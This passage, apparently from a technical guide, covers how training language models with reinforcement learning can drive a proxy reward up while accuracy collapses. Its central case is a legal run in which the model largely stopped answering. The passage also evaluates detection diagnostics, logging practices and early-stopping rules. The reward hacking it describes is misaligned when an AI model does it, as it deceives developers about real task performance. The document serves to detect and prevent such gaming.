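The training log included a "true reward" of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. This reward stayed near zero throughout, which looks as if the model merely failed to improve.

Before training, 50% of the responses were right and 40% were wrong, for an average true reward of +0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% were wrong, for an average of about +0.035. The true reward fell by less than 0.07 even though accuracy fell by 43 percentage points.

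A model that never answers gets the same score on this measure as one that guesses at random. That may be reasonable for legal advice, where a wrong answer can be worse than none, but it makes the measure a poor way to detect when reward and accuracy have separated. The study's two main diagnostics both depend on this measure.

### Rolling correlation

The first diagnostic is the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the proxy reward and the true reward over the latest 128 responses. In this run it stayed near zero, was often negative, and ended at −0.020.

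The dips probably mean little, because with 128 independent responses and no real relationship, the measured correlation would fall between -0.17 and 0.17 about 95% of the time. The researchers are right not to interpret the final value as a negative relationship. The window also pools about 16 questions with eight responses each, so differences in question difficulty can create or hide a correlation, as they can with trace length.

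A larger problem is that the proxy's correlation with correctness may have been near zero from the start. The researchers also computed a style score that depended almost entirely on length, and before training it was slightly negatively related to correctness. If the proxy was never a correlate, the run can show less about how a real correlation breaks down. But the style score result also suggests that measuring the proxy's correlation before training would have given a warning.

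Even when a correlation starts high and falls to zero, the relationship behind it may be intact. For length and correctness,

correlation = slope × (standard deviation of length / standard deviation of correctness)

where the slope is how much the chance of a right answer changes with each extra token. Suppose every extra 1,000 tokens raises that chance by 10 percentage points. If lengths have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens and correctness has one of 0.5, the correlation is 0.1 × 2/0.5 = 0.40. If training then pushes nearly every trace to the same length, with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the correlation drops to 0.02. Longer traces are still better by exactly as much as before, but the responses no longer differ enough to show it.

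In the legal run, the published error bars imply that the standard deviation of lengths fell from about 61 words to about 24. If the slope and the spread in correctness stayed the same, that drop alone would cut a correlation of 0.30 to 0.12. A developer should therefore report the slope and the spread of the feature alongside the correlation. Once the spread is close to zero, the developer can find out whether length still matters only by varying it deliberately, for example by forcing the model to answer early.

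### The regret gap

The second diagnostic, the regret gap, measures how much of the gain in the proxy has no matching gain in the true reward:

regret gap = (proxy now − proxy at start) − α × (true reward now − true reward at start)

The constant α converts true reward into proxy units. It is the covariance of the proxy and true rewards divided by the variance of the true reward, both measured over the first 10% of training. The method assumes that the two rewards rise together during this period.

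With invented numbers, suppose that each gain of 0.1 in true reward went with a gain of 0.4 in the proxy during those early steps, so α is 4:

| What happens | Proxy gain | True reward gain | α | Regret gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep rising together | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 |
| True reward stalls | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| True reward falls | 2.0 | −0.2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| True reward falls, and was already falling early on | 2.0 | −0.2 | −4 | 1.2 |

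In the last row, the true reward was already falling as the proxy rose during the early steps used to fit the formula. The formula therefore predicts a further fall, so the gap is the same as for a harmless stall.

Something like this may have happened in the legal run. The early period, when the method was setting its baseline, covered about 48 steps. On the 84 held-out questions, the model got 42 right at step 15, 37 at step 30 and 28 at step 45, so accuracy was probably already collapsing during that period. The paper doesn't give the value of α. Accuracy and the true reward moved differently in this run, so α may not have been negative.

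The regret gap ended at 1.10 after reaching nearly 2. This confirms the proxy had gained more than the true reward, but it can't show how much harm had occurred. The gap also grows harmlessly when accuracy is near its ceiling and the proxy keeps rising. Scoring missing answers as wrong would make the gap much more sensitive to the fall in accuracy. With α at 4, that fall would add about 3.4 to the gap, compared with about 0.26 under the original scoring.

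The style score was meant to flag responses that looked authoritative, whether or not they were right. It failed because it used the same features as the reward, so training raised it from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum. After that, it barely differed from one response to another.

### Perfect format and no right answers

In the legal run, the share of answered questions collapsed. The opposite failure also happens, where the model always gives an answer but never a right one. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the guide subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes it as a common complaint in online forums. A developer adds a small reward for putting the answer in a box, hoping to give the model something to learn while the questions are still too hard. The format reward climbs to 1.0 while accuracy stays at zero. (The guide illustrates this with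 a drawn curve and not with a logged run.)

Verma's explanation is that the model takes the easy points and stops there, and the suggested fix is to multiply the format reward by correctness instead of adding it. With a format bonus of 0.2, the two versions give:

| Response | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Right, boxed | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wrong, boxed | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong, no box | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the format and correctness rewards, instead of adding them, makes the log easier to read because the total can't rise without right answers. But it doesn't help the model find right answers, since GRPO still makes no update when every response to a question is wrong. Adding the rewards does produce updates, but these only teach the format and stop once every response has a box. The questions are too hard either way, and a control run trained on correctness alone would probably also be stuck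 at zero. Verma acknowledges this limit and recommends easier questions, partial credit or fine-tuning on examples first.

Verma also measured this separation while training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was the sum of a score for overlap with the right answer and several terms for good search behaviour. By step 1,000, the training score was around 0.50, but held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9%, from 26.8% at step 500. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected truncation and doubled the maximum length, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. In this case, multiplying the behaviour terms by a function of the answer score did help, because the model was already getting some answers right.

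### What to log

Standard software automatically records some of the relevant statistics. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, lists the mean and spread of each reward function, the share of truncated responses, and the average length of those that finish, among others. A developer would have to add most of the remaining statistics.

1. Log every reward term separately. In the legal run, the extra 86 words were worth only about 0.4 of the 2.2-point rise in reward, so most of the rise came from citations and legal terms. But length was what filled the token limit. The total reward would hide this. Correctness belongs in the log too, with a weight of zero if it isn't part of the reward.

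2. Count the groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, using correctness alone. Hugging Face's library reports the share of groups whose rewards have no spread, which normally catches these cases. A length reward defeats that statistic, because lengths nearly always differ. The count would suggest healthy groups even if the model had stopped solving anything.

3. Measure accuracy on held-out questions, and score missing answers as wrong. The sample has to be large enough. For an accuracy near 50%, Verma gives a 95% margin of error of 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on the small set and 55.6% on the large one. If the task has no answer key, people will have to judge a sample.

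4. Split accuracy into the share of questions answered and the accuracy among those answers. The legal run and the format failure look alike in overall accuracy, but this split separates them immediately. A falling completion rate can also appear before accuracy drops.

5. Split length by whether the response was right, wrong or unfinished, since the overall average can't show which kind changed.

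6. Track repetition as the share of responses that exceed a threshold, not as an average, and read a sample for loops that the threshold misses.

7. Recompute the within-question correlation at each checkpoint, on the same questions and with the same sampling settings. A hundred questions with 16 responses each would take 1,600 responses. Record how many of the questions had both right and wrong answers, because that number can shrink during training.

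If a learned grader supplies the reward, rephrasing responses and scoring them again can show whether the grader is rewarding style. If users will take a majority vote over several responses, the accuracy of the most common answer matters more than the accuracy of a single response.

All of these need comparing with the control run at the same step.

### Stopping on the proxy alone

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true reward during training. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action. A policy is then a point in space, and each reward function has a direction in which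 it rises fastest. Let θ be the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's.

Suppose training follows the steepest path up the proxy reward. At first it moves straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle θ between the two rewards' directions is below 90°. Eventually the path reaches a boundary, because an action's probability can't fall below zero, and it has to bend. If the path now runs at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, its angle to the true reward's direction could be as large as φ + θ. Once that sum passes 90°, the true reward may be falling while the proxy still rises.

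The proxy's rate of gain is proportional to cos φ, so the developer can detect this point from the proxy alone. The rule is to stop when

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × the fastest possible rate of gain

With θ at 30°, training stops when the proxy is rising at less than half its fastest possible rate. At 10° the threshold is 17% of that rate, and at 60° it is 87%. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, so anyone implementing the rule should follow the paper's corollary.)

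Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent crosses one square at a time. Without the rule, the true reward dropped in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every drop, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is designed for the worst case, so it stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall.

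The guarantee depends on θ being an upper bound on the true angle. If the true angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. The claim that the stopping point is the best in the worst case also assumes that the proxy's rate of gain keeps falling. If it doesn't, the rule still prevents a drop but may stop at a worse point.

These conditions are hard to meet for a language model. Every partial response is a separate situation, so nobody can write out the occupancy measure, and estimating it from samples would be noisy. Estimating θ also requires some measurements of the true reward, which the developer could use to check accuracy directly. The warning sign still applies to language models. When the proxy reward rises less and less for each further change in the policy, its gains are more likely to come with a loss of accuracy.

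### Stopping on held-out accuracy

A more practical rule, from *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is to stop a run after the held-out score falls twice in a row and keep the best checkpoint. In the paper's simulations, the reward and the score had separated in 98.3% of the runs the rule stopped, and it wrongly stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs. When the standard deviation of the noise in each score rose to 0.12, those figures worsened to 81.1% and 14.0%.

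All of the training curves were synthetic, and the healthy ones kept improving to the end, which makes the rule look safer than it is. Real runs often level off. If a flat run's scores vary only through independent noise, any three in a row have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order, and over ten evaluations the rule would stop the run about 77% of the time. Stopping a run that has finished improving does little damage, but the stop isn't evidence of reward hacking.

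The rule can also miss a slow decline. Scores of 60, 58, 59, 57, 58 and 56 never fall twice in a row.

Frequent evaluation allows training to stop sooner. In the simulations, evaluating every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%. In the legal run, the scores at steps 15, 30 and 45 would have triggered the rule within the first tenth of training. With EvalStop's default of one evaluation every 15% of the run, the earliest possible stop would have been around step 214.

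A better rule would require a fall larger than the noise, measured against both the best checkpoint so far and the control run. Using the same questions each time makes smaller falls detectable. Suppose that out of 500 questions, 40 change from right to wrong between two checkpoints and 15 change from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 5 points. If the two scores were treated as separate samples near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points, and the fall could be noise. Counting only the questions that changed reduces the margin to about 3 points, which is smaller than the fall.

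The developer should then test the checkpoint they keep on a fresh set of questions. Its original score will tend to overstate how good it is, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.
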